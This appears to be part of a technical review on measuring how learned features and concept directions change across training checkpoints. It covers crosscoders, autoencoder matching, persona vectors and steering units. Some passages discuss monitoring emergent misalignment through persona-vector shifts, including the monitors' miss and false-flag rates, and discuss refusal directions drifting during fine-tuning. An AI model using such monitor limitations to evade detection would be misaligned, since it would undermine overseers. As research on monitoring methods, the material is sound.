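Delisle and Tan remove the first component from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction. They tested this on crosscoders for layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the end of training. Without the correction, only 2.7 percent of the 50 features that contributed most to the reconstruction had a match in a crosscoder trained from a different starting point. With the correction, 93 percent did. Training on two identical copies of the activations gave almost the same result, so the instability came from the method rather than from a difference between checkpoints.

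The correction does not settle how many features are exclusive to one checkpoint. Delisle and Tan counted these features in separate runs on the same pair, this time using the length of one direction divided by the sum of both lengths, with cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9. They found none with TopK crosscoders or with crosscoders trained with a joint penalty. With the summed L1 penalty, the result depended on the weight $\lambda$.

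| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Average number of active features | Exclusive to step 71,000 | Exclusive to the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

With the weakest penalty, the model seems to have lost many features during the second half of training, while with the strongest, almost nothing seems to have changed. The weakest penalty is unrealistic because almost a third of the dictionary is active at once, and the counts come from a single starting point. But every row uses the same two checkpoints, so the differences between rows come entirely from how the crosscoder was trained.

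If shrinkage were the only effect, the number of exclusive features would rise with the penalty, not fall. But a stronger penalty also leaves fewer features active, and competition may then favor shared ones. Whatever the cause, counts of exclusive features can be compared between pairs of checkpoints only if the penalty is the same, and even then the absolute count means little.

Removing the first component also leaves much of the dictionary unstable. In the Pythia crosscoders, 70 percent of active features had a match in another run before the correction, and 66 percent did after it. About a third of the features would therefore differ if the researcher retrained the crosscoder on the same two checkpoints. To claim that a particular feature appeared between those checkpoints, the researcher needs at least a second crosscoder with a different starting point, as well as a check by latent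 scaling.

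## Tracking features through pretraining

A crosscoder trained on two checkpoints can suggest which features a model gained or lost between them. To follow features through a whole pretraining run, researchers need a way to tell whether a feature at step 80,000 is the same as one at step 1,000. They also need a rule for when a feature counts as present, and an estimate of how many features would seem to appear or vanish even if the model had not changed. Some studies train a new sparse autoencoder at every checkpoint and match the features afterward. Others apply the final checkpoint's autoencoder to earlier checkpoints, or train one dictionary on all checkpoints together.

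### Matching features by their activations

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. They recorded every feature's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and counted a feature as alive if it was active on at least 100 of them (0.5 percent). They paired features one to one between neighboring checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between activations, and kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. An unmatched feature at the earlier checkpoint counts as a death, and one at the later checkpoint counts as a birth. A chain of matches forms a lineage.

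Matching by activations can still track a feature when training rotates the residual stream, because the feature may respond to the same tokens even though its direction has changed. In the longest-lived lineages, activations at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones, but directions were almost unrelated to their final values. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a feature's function settles before its direction. Part of this contrast comes from the selection rule, which required a lineage to have correlated activations but not a stable direction.

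A lineage can also drift. If a feature is active on 100 of the 20,000 tokens, always with equal strength, it can pass the cutoff by staying active on only 51 of them. After two such steps, it may share as few as 2 tokens with the original. Comparing each lineage's activations with its final ones guards against this, and Stecher and colleagues did so for the long-lived lineages.

Features whose activations were spread more widely over tokens at step 1,000 were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the features in the broadest quarter had lineages that reached the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6 percent in the narrowest quarter. For Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 percent. The threshold for counting a feature as alive accounts for part of this gap. A feature active on 105 tokens falls below the threshold if it loses six, whereas one active on 2,000 can lose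 1,900 and still count as alive.

Stecher and colleagues focus on "persistent carriers", lineages present in at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. These counts are hard to reconcile with the survival rates. The broadest quarter in Pythia-160M contained about 800 features, so a 43 percent survival rate would leave about 340 lineages at the end, but only 37 carriers were present at all six checkpoints. Judging by an appendix, carriers also had to be broad enough to cover the activity of many narrower features, which might explain the difference.

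The carriers seem to contribute to the model's predictions. In Pythia-410M, removing them all at once raised the loss by 0.52 nats, while removing a similar number of less persistent features of comparable breadth raised it by 0.14 nats. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57 nats, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

### The seed-to-seed baseline

Autoencoders differ from seed to seed, so matching two from the same checkpoint by the same rule gives a null baseline: the number of births and deaths to expect when the model has not changed. Failures to match unchanged features compound over a chain of checkpoints. If each of the five comparisons between step 1,000 and the end of training matches an unchanged feature with the same probability, independently of the others, the apparent survival rate of unchanged features is that probability to the fifth power.

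| Match rate between seeds | Apparent deaths per comparison | Apparent survival over five comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 77% |
| 85% | 15% | 44% |
| 70% | 30% | 17% |
| 36% | 64% | 0.6% |

A match rate of about 85 percent for broad features and 36 percent for narrow ones would therefore reproduce both survival figures for Pythia-160M even if the model had never changed. Match failures are not actually independent, since some features are easy to find every time, but the calculation shows how much the survival figures depend on the match rate. Delisle and Tan retrained their crosscoders on the same pair of checkpoints and failed to match about a third of the features, though they used a different method.

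Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from several other initializations and found that the number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent. They do not report a match rate between seeds, so two runs could each have about 50 carriers with none in common. They also report no match rate for their autoencoder quality control. At the last measured layer of Pythia-160M, an autoencoder with ten times the training budget had 38 living features instead of 37, but these need not be the same features.

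That layer shows how an autoencoder's failure can be mistaken for a change in the model. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the autoencoder's count of living features fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. With the larger training budget, the two replacements did about the same damage. The layer did change, since its effective rank fell from 84 to 28 over the same 40,000 steps. But the autoencoder described the layer no better than a constant vector would, so its counts are not good evidence that more than 500 features died there.

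The study's evidence for an early burst of births is stronger. Stecher and colleagues counted births in Pythia-160M, weighting each newborn feature by the number of tokens on which it is active. They found 1.29 million between steps 0 and 1,000, 154,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and an average of about 23,000 in each of the four later comparisons. If mismatches between autoencoders produced a constant number of false births, that number could not exceed the later average, so nearly all the early births would be real. However, autoencoders may be much less reproducible on a nearly random model, so the baseline for false births should be measured at every checkpoint, not just the last.

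With two autoencoders per checkpoint, a researcher can roughly correct for differences between seeds. If 70 percent of features match between seeds and 63 percent match between checkpoints, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests that about 10 percent of the features changed, rather than the uncorrected 37 percent.

### Shared dictionaries

Applying the final checkpoint's autoencoder to earlier checkpoints avoids having to match features between separately trained dictionaries. But its dictionary contains only features that the final model has, so it cannot find a feature that existed early and vanished. If it doesn't detect one of the final model's features in an earlier checkpoint, the feature may still have been present there in another direction.

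*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three designs on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. Each row is one token's output embedding. The rows belong to the same tokens at every checkpoint, so a dictionary can be trained on the weights without any text.

The autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed that checkpoint's rows well but failed on early checkpoints. Separate autoencoders worked at every checkpoint but used 11 to 14 percent of their 8,192 features for each row. A shared dictionary with the same number of features used 1.9 to 3.5 percent and explained a share of variance within 0.1 of theirs at every checkpoint. The shared dictionary had as many parameters as all 32 separate autoencoders combined. The separate autoencoders also trained for a third as many passes through the data, which may explain some of the difference in the number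 of features used.

The shared dictionary keeps feature identities stable partly by assumption. It gives each token one fixed strength per feature, while the feature's direction and length can change between checkpoints. A feature is active for a token when the strength multiplied by the direction's length exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature has strength 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the threshold is 0.5. At length 0.1, it is active for neither token. At length 0.3, it is active only for "cat", and at length 1, for both. It can never be active for "dog" alone, so if training moved a feature from one group of tokens to another, the dictionary would need two features to represent the move.

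He et al. classify features by how the length of each feature's direction vector changes over training. They use a sparsity penalty that levels off for large contributions, which reduces the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The proportion of features in each class still depends heavily on the dictionary's settings.

| Model | Number of features | Sparsity weight | Early, then decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
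|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |

Different seeds with the same settings gave proportions within about one percentage point of each other. Agreement between seeds is necessary but not sufficient, because a method can reproduce its own bias. When He and colleagues trained a Pythia-1B dictionary only on checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share of early, decaying features fell from 24 to 0.02 percent. Using only the later part of the original dictionary's curves still gave 25 percent, so the result depended on which checkpoints trained the dictionary.

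The timing of the largest changes was much more robust. He and colleagues combined six measures of change, including how far directions turned and how much their lengths changed, and looked for the period when all six were high. That period fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. The largest movement came just before it in measures that used no dictionary. These results support the claim that the unembedding reorganized early, but they don't establish what percentage of its features persisted.

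### When a feature begins to affect the output

*Crosscoding Through Time* trains crosscoders on the middle-layer activations of two or three pretraining checkpoints. Its norm-based index is the length of a feature's direction in the later checkpoint divided by the sum of its lengths in both checkpoints. A value near 1 suggests that the feature emerged between the checkpoints, and a value near 0 suggests that it vanished. The crosscoders use the L1 penalty, so this index has the shrinkage problem described in the previous section.

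The study therefore adds an index based on each feature's effect on grammar. For a sentence beginning such as "The octopi", it uses integrated gradients to estimate how removing a feature would change the model's probability of "have" relative to "has". The index is the size of this effect at the later checkpoint divided by the sum of its sizes at both checkpoints.

To validate the indices, the study removed ten important features per task, one at a time, and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, this comparison had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the norm-based index and 0.95 with the effect-based index. The gap was largest in one task between 128 million and 1 billion training tokens, where the correlations were 0.32 and 0.93. A direction's length can therefore be a poor guide to when a feature starts to matter. But the effect-based index estimates the effects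 of the same removals used to test it, so its high correlation mainly confirms that the gradient approximation is accurate.

The index can also exaggerate how suddenly features emerge, because the study sets average effects below 0.1 to zero. If the study applies this cutoff before computing the ratio, a feature whose effect grows from 0.09 to 0.11 gets an index of 1, as if it had been absent at the earlier checkpoint. Without the cutoff, the index would be 0.55. The index also ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts equally at the other gets 0.5, the same value as a stable feature.

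A feature's effect on the output also depends on the unembedding, which is still changing during pretraining. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, He and colleagues could read whether a subject was singular or plural almost perfectly from the final activations, but the model's choice between verb forms was at chance. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, which come before and after the unembedding reorganizes. If a feature's effect grows between them, the feature may have existed earlier and become usable only when the unembedding changed. Probing the same activations would help determine whether this happened.

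### How persistence rules set the counts

Features often cross a threshold several times. For example, a feature might be active at 2 checkpoints, inactive at 1, active at 3, inactive at 3, active at 3 and inactive at the last 5. A study must therefore decide how long a feature has to be active before it counts as born, and how long inactive before it counts as dead.

| Rule | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
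| Count every change | 3 | 3 |
| Birth after 3 active checkpoints in a row, death after 3 inactive ones | 2 | 2 |
| Birth after 3 active checkpoints in a row, death after 5 inactive ones | 1 | 1 |

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, use the last of these rules to follow features in an image classifier over 300 epochs. They sample every epoch near the one a feature comes from, but only every tenth epoch farther away. A feature that is inactive for 20 epochs therefore counts as dead where sampling is dense, because the gap covers about 20 checkpoints, but not where sampling is sparse, because the gap covers only about 2. Defining the rule in epochs or training steps would avoid this inconsistency.

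The threshold for counting a feature as active also varies between features, because it is half of the feature's highest similarity to any other checkpoint and layer. A feature whose highest similarity is 0.9 needs more than 0.45 to count as active, while one whose highest is 0.2 needs only 0.1. A feature that autoencoders rarely rediscover can therefore seem long-lived.

Järve and colleagues compute this similarity both by applying the original autoencoder unchanged and by finding the best match in a newly trained one, then keep the higher score. This helps recover features whose directions have moved, but it also makes chance similarities more likely to count as persistence, because there are two scores to choose from and the best match comes from up to 960 candidates. They acknowledge that stronger claims would require several seeds. Their finding that most movement between layers happens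 early in training is less sensitive to these choices than the average lifetimes are, but neither result has a seed-to-seed baseline.

A selection rule can even guarantee the result it is used to support. Stecher and colleagues first required a carrier to be present at four checkpoints, then five, then all six. The share of carriers already present at step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint, rose from 73 to 86 to 100 percent, which they interpret as a stronger sign of early formation. But a lineage present at all six checkpoints must be present at the earliest one. The number of carriers present at step 1,000 was 37 under every definition, and their share rose only because the total fell from 51 to 43 to 37.

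### Automatically written descriptions

Even when a feature is well matched across checkpoints, a researcher needs a description of it to say what the model learned. Usually one language model writes the description from examples of text that activate the feature, and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these scores depend on the evaluation procedure, using autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

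They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of stable differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. If these variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues consider good. Values below 0.5 are poor, and sampling error can make an estimate slightly negative. A low ICC can also occur when the features differ little from one another, even if the noise is modest.

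The study used four scores. Simulation measures how well a language model can predict the activation at each token. Detection tests whether the model can tell activating texts from others, and fuzzing tests whether it can judge if marked tokens fit the description. Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur on texts that fit the description. In each cell, the first value is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

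| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Together, these four choices accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. Four sources combined are more likely to exceed one, but there were also single sources that accounted for more than autoencoder type. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and autoencoder type for less than 7 percent. Autoencoder type had its largest share, 11 percent, for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where the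 corpus accounted for 50 percent.

A researcher who draws new examples at each checkpoint would therefore see many features appear to become easier or harder to describe even if the features had not changed. If detection scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and an ICC of 0.18, two scores for an unchanged feature typically differ by $0.1\sqrt{2(1-0.18)}\approx0.13$. Two averages over 250 unchanged features with independent errors typically differ by only 0.008. Average scores can therefore be compared between checkpoints even when scores for individual features cannot. Averaging each feature's score over repeated draws also helps, but raising an ICC of 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws, and with an ICC near zero, no practical number of draws would be enough.

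Every checkpoint should use the same corpus, rule for selecting examples, prompts, and exact versions of the explainer and scoring model. Van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the scoring model, but they cite earlier work showing that the choice affects scores. A feature's strongest examples can change during training, so they should be selected again at each checkpoint from the same pool of texts. Requiring ten activating examples excluded 51 percent of the features in Apertus-8B, so if features activate more rarely as training proceeds, the average at a later checkpoint may cover a different set of features.

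To test whether a feature still responds to the same thing, a researcher should also keep its description fixed, writing it at one checkpoint and scoring it at the others. This keeps differences between descriptions from affecting the comparison. As with a frozen probe, a falling score may mean that the feature now responds to something else, and finding out what requires a new description.

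## How far a model has moved along a concept direction

A researcher who already knows which trait to follow can represent it with a single direction in the residual stream, without a dictionary of features. The summary statistic is how far the activations move along that direction between two checkpoints. A claim such as "fine-tuning made the model more sycophantic" may rest on this one number. Its size depends on the unit, and even its sign can depend on how the researcher extracted the direction.

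### From contrasting prompts to a projected shift

Most concept directions are differences of means. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, wrote five instructions telling a chat model to show a trait and five telling it to do the opposite. They paired each instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token of every prompt. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the averages over the 150 prompts of each kind, the direction is

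$$d=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert}.$$

They then ran 115 neutral prompts through the original model and every later checkpoint. If the average activation is $\bar h^{(0)}$ in the original model and $\bar h^{(k)}$ at checkpoint $k$, the projected shift is

$$\Delta s=(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)})\cdot d .$$

For example, if $d=(0.6,0.8)$ and the average activation moves from $(1,2)$ to $(3,3)$, the shift is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$.

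In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed using such directions, which they call persona vectors, to monitor and control character traits. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether shifts along an "evil" persona vector could detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the shift along the evil vector had an AUC of 0.939. It missed 3.7 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5 percent of the safe ones. A predictor that combined shifts along seven trait directions, including honesty and sycophancy, had an AUC of 0.989 and flagged 2.0 percent of the safe checkpoints.

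Harmless fine-tuning can also produce a large shift. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. The harmless data moved the LLaMA model 72 percent as far as the dangerous data, and the Qwen model 65 percent. Yet at most 0.46 percent of answers were misaligned after training on the harmless data, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent after training on the dangerous data.

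*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared the shifts of 24 models fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B-Base to show different traits. All 276 pairs had a positive cosine, even those for opposite traits, largely because each shift had a component along one common axis that was about half the shift's length. If the remaining parts were perpendicular to one another, this axis alone would give a cosine of about $0.52^2=0.27$. A researcher therefore needs a control model fine-tuned on unrelated data to show how much of a shift is specific to the trait.

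### Four units for the same movement

Let $d=(1,0)$. At the earlier checkpoint, the average activation for neutral prompts is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and the projections onto $d$ have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The table compares two possible later checkpoints, one where every activation has doubled and one where the average activation has moved 3 units along $d$ and nothing else has changed.

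| Statistic | Earlier checkpoint | All activations doubled | Moved along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Projection divided by activation length at the same checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Projection divided by standard deviation at the same checkpoint | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shift divided by activation length at the earlier checkpoint | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cosine between the shift and $d$ | undefined | 0.60 | 1 |

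The raw projection doubles in both cases. Dividing by the activation length at the same checkpoint removes the change that comes from length alone. Nghiem and colleagues instead divide every shift by the activation length in the original model. This helps compare different models, whose activation lengths varied by a factor of about 80, but it does not correct for growth in length during a run, as the fourth row shows.

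The relative projection can also change when the raw projection does not. If the second coordinate grows from 4 to 12 while the first stays at 3, the relative projection falls from 0.60 to 0.24.

A shift measured in standard deviations is easy to interpret because it is relative to the ordinary variation between prompts. However, the result depends on the choice of prompts, and training can change the variation. If fine-tuning makes the activations more uniform and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, an average projection that stays at 3 goes from 3 standard deviations to 6. Dividing both checkpoints' projections by the earlier checkpoint's standard deviation avoids this, but then a doubling of all activations appears as movement.

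The cosine between the shift and $d$ does not measure how far the model moved. In Nghiem and colleagues' LLaMA and Gemma runs, fine-tuning on harmless mathematics and on bad medical advice shifted the seven trait scores in almost the same direction, and only the size of the shift distinguished the two. In the table, this cosine is also 0.60 when every activation doubles, because the shift then points along the average activation. As with other cosines, the result depends on where the activations lie relative to the origin.

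### When activation length carries information

If training rescales the whole residual stream, RMSNorm cancels the change, so the relative unit suits claims about what the next layer receives. Length matters if only part of the stream grows, because each layer adds its output to the activation before the next normalization. Suppose the activation at layer 10 has length 4 and lies entirely along a concept direction, and a later layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The concept component is then 71 percent as long as the combined activation. If training doubles the activation at layer 10 but not the later addition, the figure rises to 89 percent. The relative projection at layer 10 is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect the concept's greater weight in the later layers.

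An activation's length also affects learning, because normalization divides the gradient by roughly that length. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time and found that the product of gradient norm and activation size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95.

McClendon and colleagues also measured how activation size changes during training. They continued a run from a checkpoint near its peak activation size, with and without weight decay. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate also decayed. If activation length fell by 18 percent while the relative projection stayed the same, the raw projection would also fall by 18 percent.

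A ratio can also mislead. The largest coordinate divided by the median can keep rising while the largest coordinate shrinks, if the median shrinks faster. For example, if the largest coordinate falls from 100 to 90 and the median from 1 to 0.6, the ratio rises from 100 to 150.

Other design choices can make activations grow throughout training. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) added trainable scale factors to a model's weight matrices. Without weight decay on these factors, the layers' outputs to the residual stream kept growing, and a small weight decay suppressed the growth. They also found that the norms of ordinary weight matrices settle at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. If the learning rate fell to a quarter and training continued long enough, the norms would halve. Raw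 projections are therefore especially hard to compare across a change in learning rate.

Comparisons should also use the same layer, since activation norms usually grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that they grow by a factor of 4.3 across the layers analyzed in GPT-2 small and by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

### Steering strength across models

Steering adds a concept direction to a model's activations, so steering strength also needs a unit. A raw coefficient of 5 is a large intervention if activations have length 10 and a small one if they have length 500. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined this problem in an audit of 17 models from five families.

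They first added raw difference vectors at a fixed coefficient to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and measured the probability of a target word's first token. The length of the added vector varied between 12 and 27 percent of the activation length, with no clear relation to model size, but the effect grew steadily with model size, which made larger models appear easier to steer.

Wu and colleagues then set the steering strength as a fraction of activation length and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. They also changed the outcome measure to how much steering favored the target over a control, such as Paris over Tokyo. Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend across sizes was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 with each doubling of model size (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

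Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of three flaws (raw units, a poor outcome measure, or a fixed layer and strength) removes the original trend. Their follow-up test supports this only for the outcome measure, because all four conditions used the improved measure. With raw units and a fixed layer and strength, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62. The audit shows that the evidence for a trend was unreliable, but it does not isolate the effect of the units or rule out a moderate trend, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

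Measuring steering strength as a fraction of activation length was also misleading when the layer and strength were fixed. The share of concepts that passed every control was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest, which could look like a sharp decline. When the layer and strength were chosen for each model on separate concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. Stronger steering eventually damages the output, and the best strength differed between models, so steering by the same fraction of activation length may not have the same effect in each model.

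The audit compared separately trained models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used the same relative unit for 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B because activation lengths varied substantially over pretraining. Vectors extracted after only 0.22 percent of pretraining steered the model. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector had little effect even at the end.

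### Keeping or recomputing the direction

A fixed direction measures every checkpoint along the same axis, but like a frozen probe, it can stop tracking the trait. Suppose instructions for and against a trait produce average activations of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ at the earlier checkpoint, and $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ at the later one. If the average for neutral prompts moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0,0.5)$, its score along the old direction stays at 0, even though it is now closer to the average for the instructions in favor of the trait. Recomputing the direction gives a score of 0.5, but comparing that with the earlier 0 assumes that the two axes measure the same trait in the same unit.

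The two kinds of instructions can instead serve as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. If $\bar h$ is the average activation for neutral prompts and every average comes from the same checkpoint, the model's position is

$$p=\frac{(\bar h-\bar h^-)\cdot(\bar h^+-\bar h^-)}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert^2}.$$

$p$ is 0 at the average for instructions against the trait and 1 at the average for instructions in favor. In the example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Rotating the activations, rescaling them uniformly or adding the same vector to all of them leaves $p$ unchanged. But the two averages can move, for instance if fine-tuning makes the model pay less attention to instructions, so papers should also report the distance between them.

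Several studies recompute a refusal direction, the difference between average activations for malicious and benign requests. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked this direction over ten epochs of fine-tuning in three models. It drifted steadily away from the original direction, changing most early in training. Penalizing changes in the activations' projections onto the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that drift makes models less safe. However, the penalty could protect refusals directly by keeping activations in place along the original direction, regardless of how the recomputed direction changes.

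*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found only a weak relation between drift and degradation. Cosines between the original and recomputed refusal directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model, and a cosine near 1 did not guarantee little degradation.

Sampling error can also look like drift. Let $r=\bar h^+-\bar h^-$ be the true difference of means, and suppose each class has covariance $S$. If a researcher estimates an unchanged $r$ twice, from separate samples of $n$ prompts per class, the cosine between the estimates is about

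$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2+2\operatorname{tr}(S)/n}.$$

With $\lVert r\rVert=1$, $\operatorname{tr}(S)=10$ and $n=50$, this is 0.71. If fine-tuning halves the length of $r$ without rotating it, the expected cosine between the checkpoints falls to about 0.52. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints cancels much of this error. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that cosines between resampled refusal directions were usually above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between checkpoints would be weak evidence of a change.

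A cosine is more informative alongside other measurements. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the length of the recomputed refusal vector and its cosine with the original. It then removes the direction from every activation and measures how much the refusal rate falls, which tests whether the checkpoint still relies on it.

### Different vectors with the same effect

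A concept direction can change a lot between checkpoints without a large change in its effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the earliest persona vectors could steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain mathematically why behavior alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to each coordinate of the activation. If $Jv_0=0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have about the same effect on the logits.

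Two researchers with equally effective steering vectors can report opposite changes in a trait from the same shift in activations. Suppose a logit depends only on the first coordinate of the activation, so that $v=(1,0)$ and $v'=(1,1)$ steer equally well. If training shifts the average activation by $(1,-2)$, the projection of that shift onto $v$ is 1, but its projection onto $v'$, scaled to length 1, is −0.71.

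The proof needs a $v_0$ that satisfies $Jv_0=0$ for every prompt, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so such a vector may not exist. In one experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added to $v$ a perpendicular vector of equal length and compared the change in the logits with the change from replacing $v$ by a random vector. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the second. If the model responded equally to all directions, we would expect a ratio of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, because the first intervention is shorter by that factor. The Qwen result is therefore not evidence that the model ignores perpendicular directions. In Llama, the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68.

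The practical claim that quite different vectors can steer in similar ways has better support. Besides the persona-vector result, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that two methods produced nearly perpendicular directions on one task, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.03. The methods it compared still steered similarly on most tasks. Successful steering therefore does not show that a direction is suitable for measuring a trait. Researchers should use the same extraction method at every checkpoint and check whether a second method gives the same trend.

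### Following a student toward its teacher

Some experiments supply a target direction in advance. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) defined the teacher's vector as its average activation under the cat instruction minus its average under a neutral one. They then measured the cosine between this vector and the student's shift from its starting point.

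The cosine rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. It stayed near 0.1 for the null baseline, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. The cosine can rise without the student moving farther along the teacher's vector. For example, if the vector is $(1,0)$ and the shift changes from $(1,3)$ to $(1,1)$, the cosine rises from 0.32 to 0.71, but the projection is 1 both times. Reporting the projection alongside the cosine would show whether the student moved farther along the vector.

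Blank and colleagues also tested whether the final shift affected behavior. Adding it to the original model made the trait more common. Resetting the student's activation component along that direction to the original model's value removed more than half of the trait-related behavior. In further experiments, they steered teachers with random vectors and with vectors that only weakly produced a trait. The students learned these vectors too, but acquired a trait only when adding the vector to the original model could also produce it.
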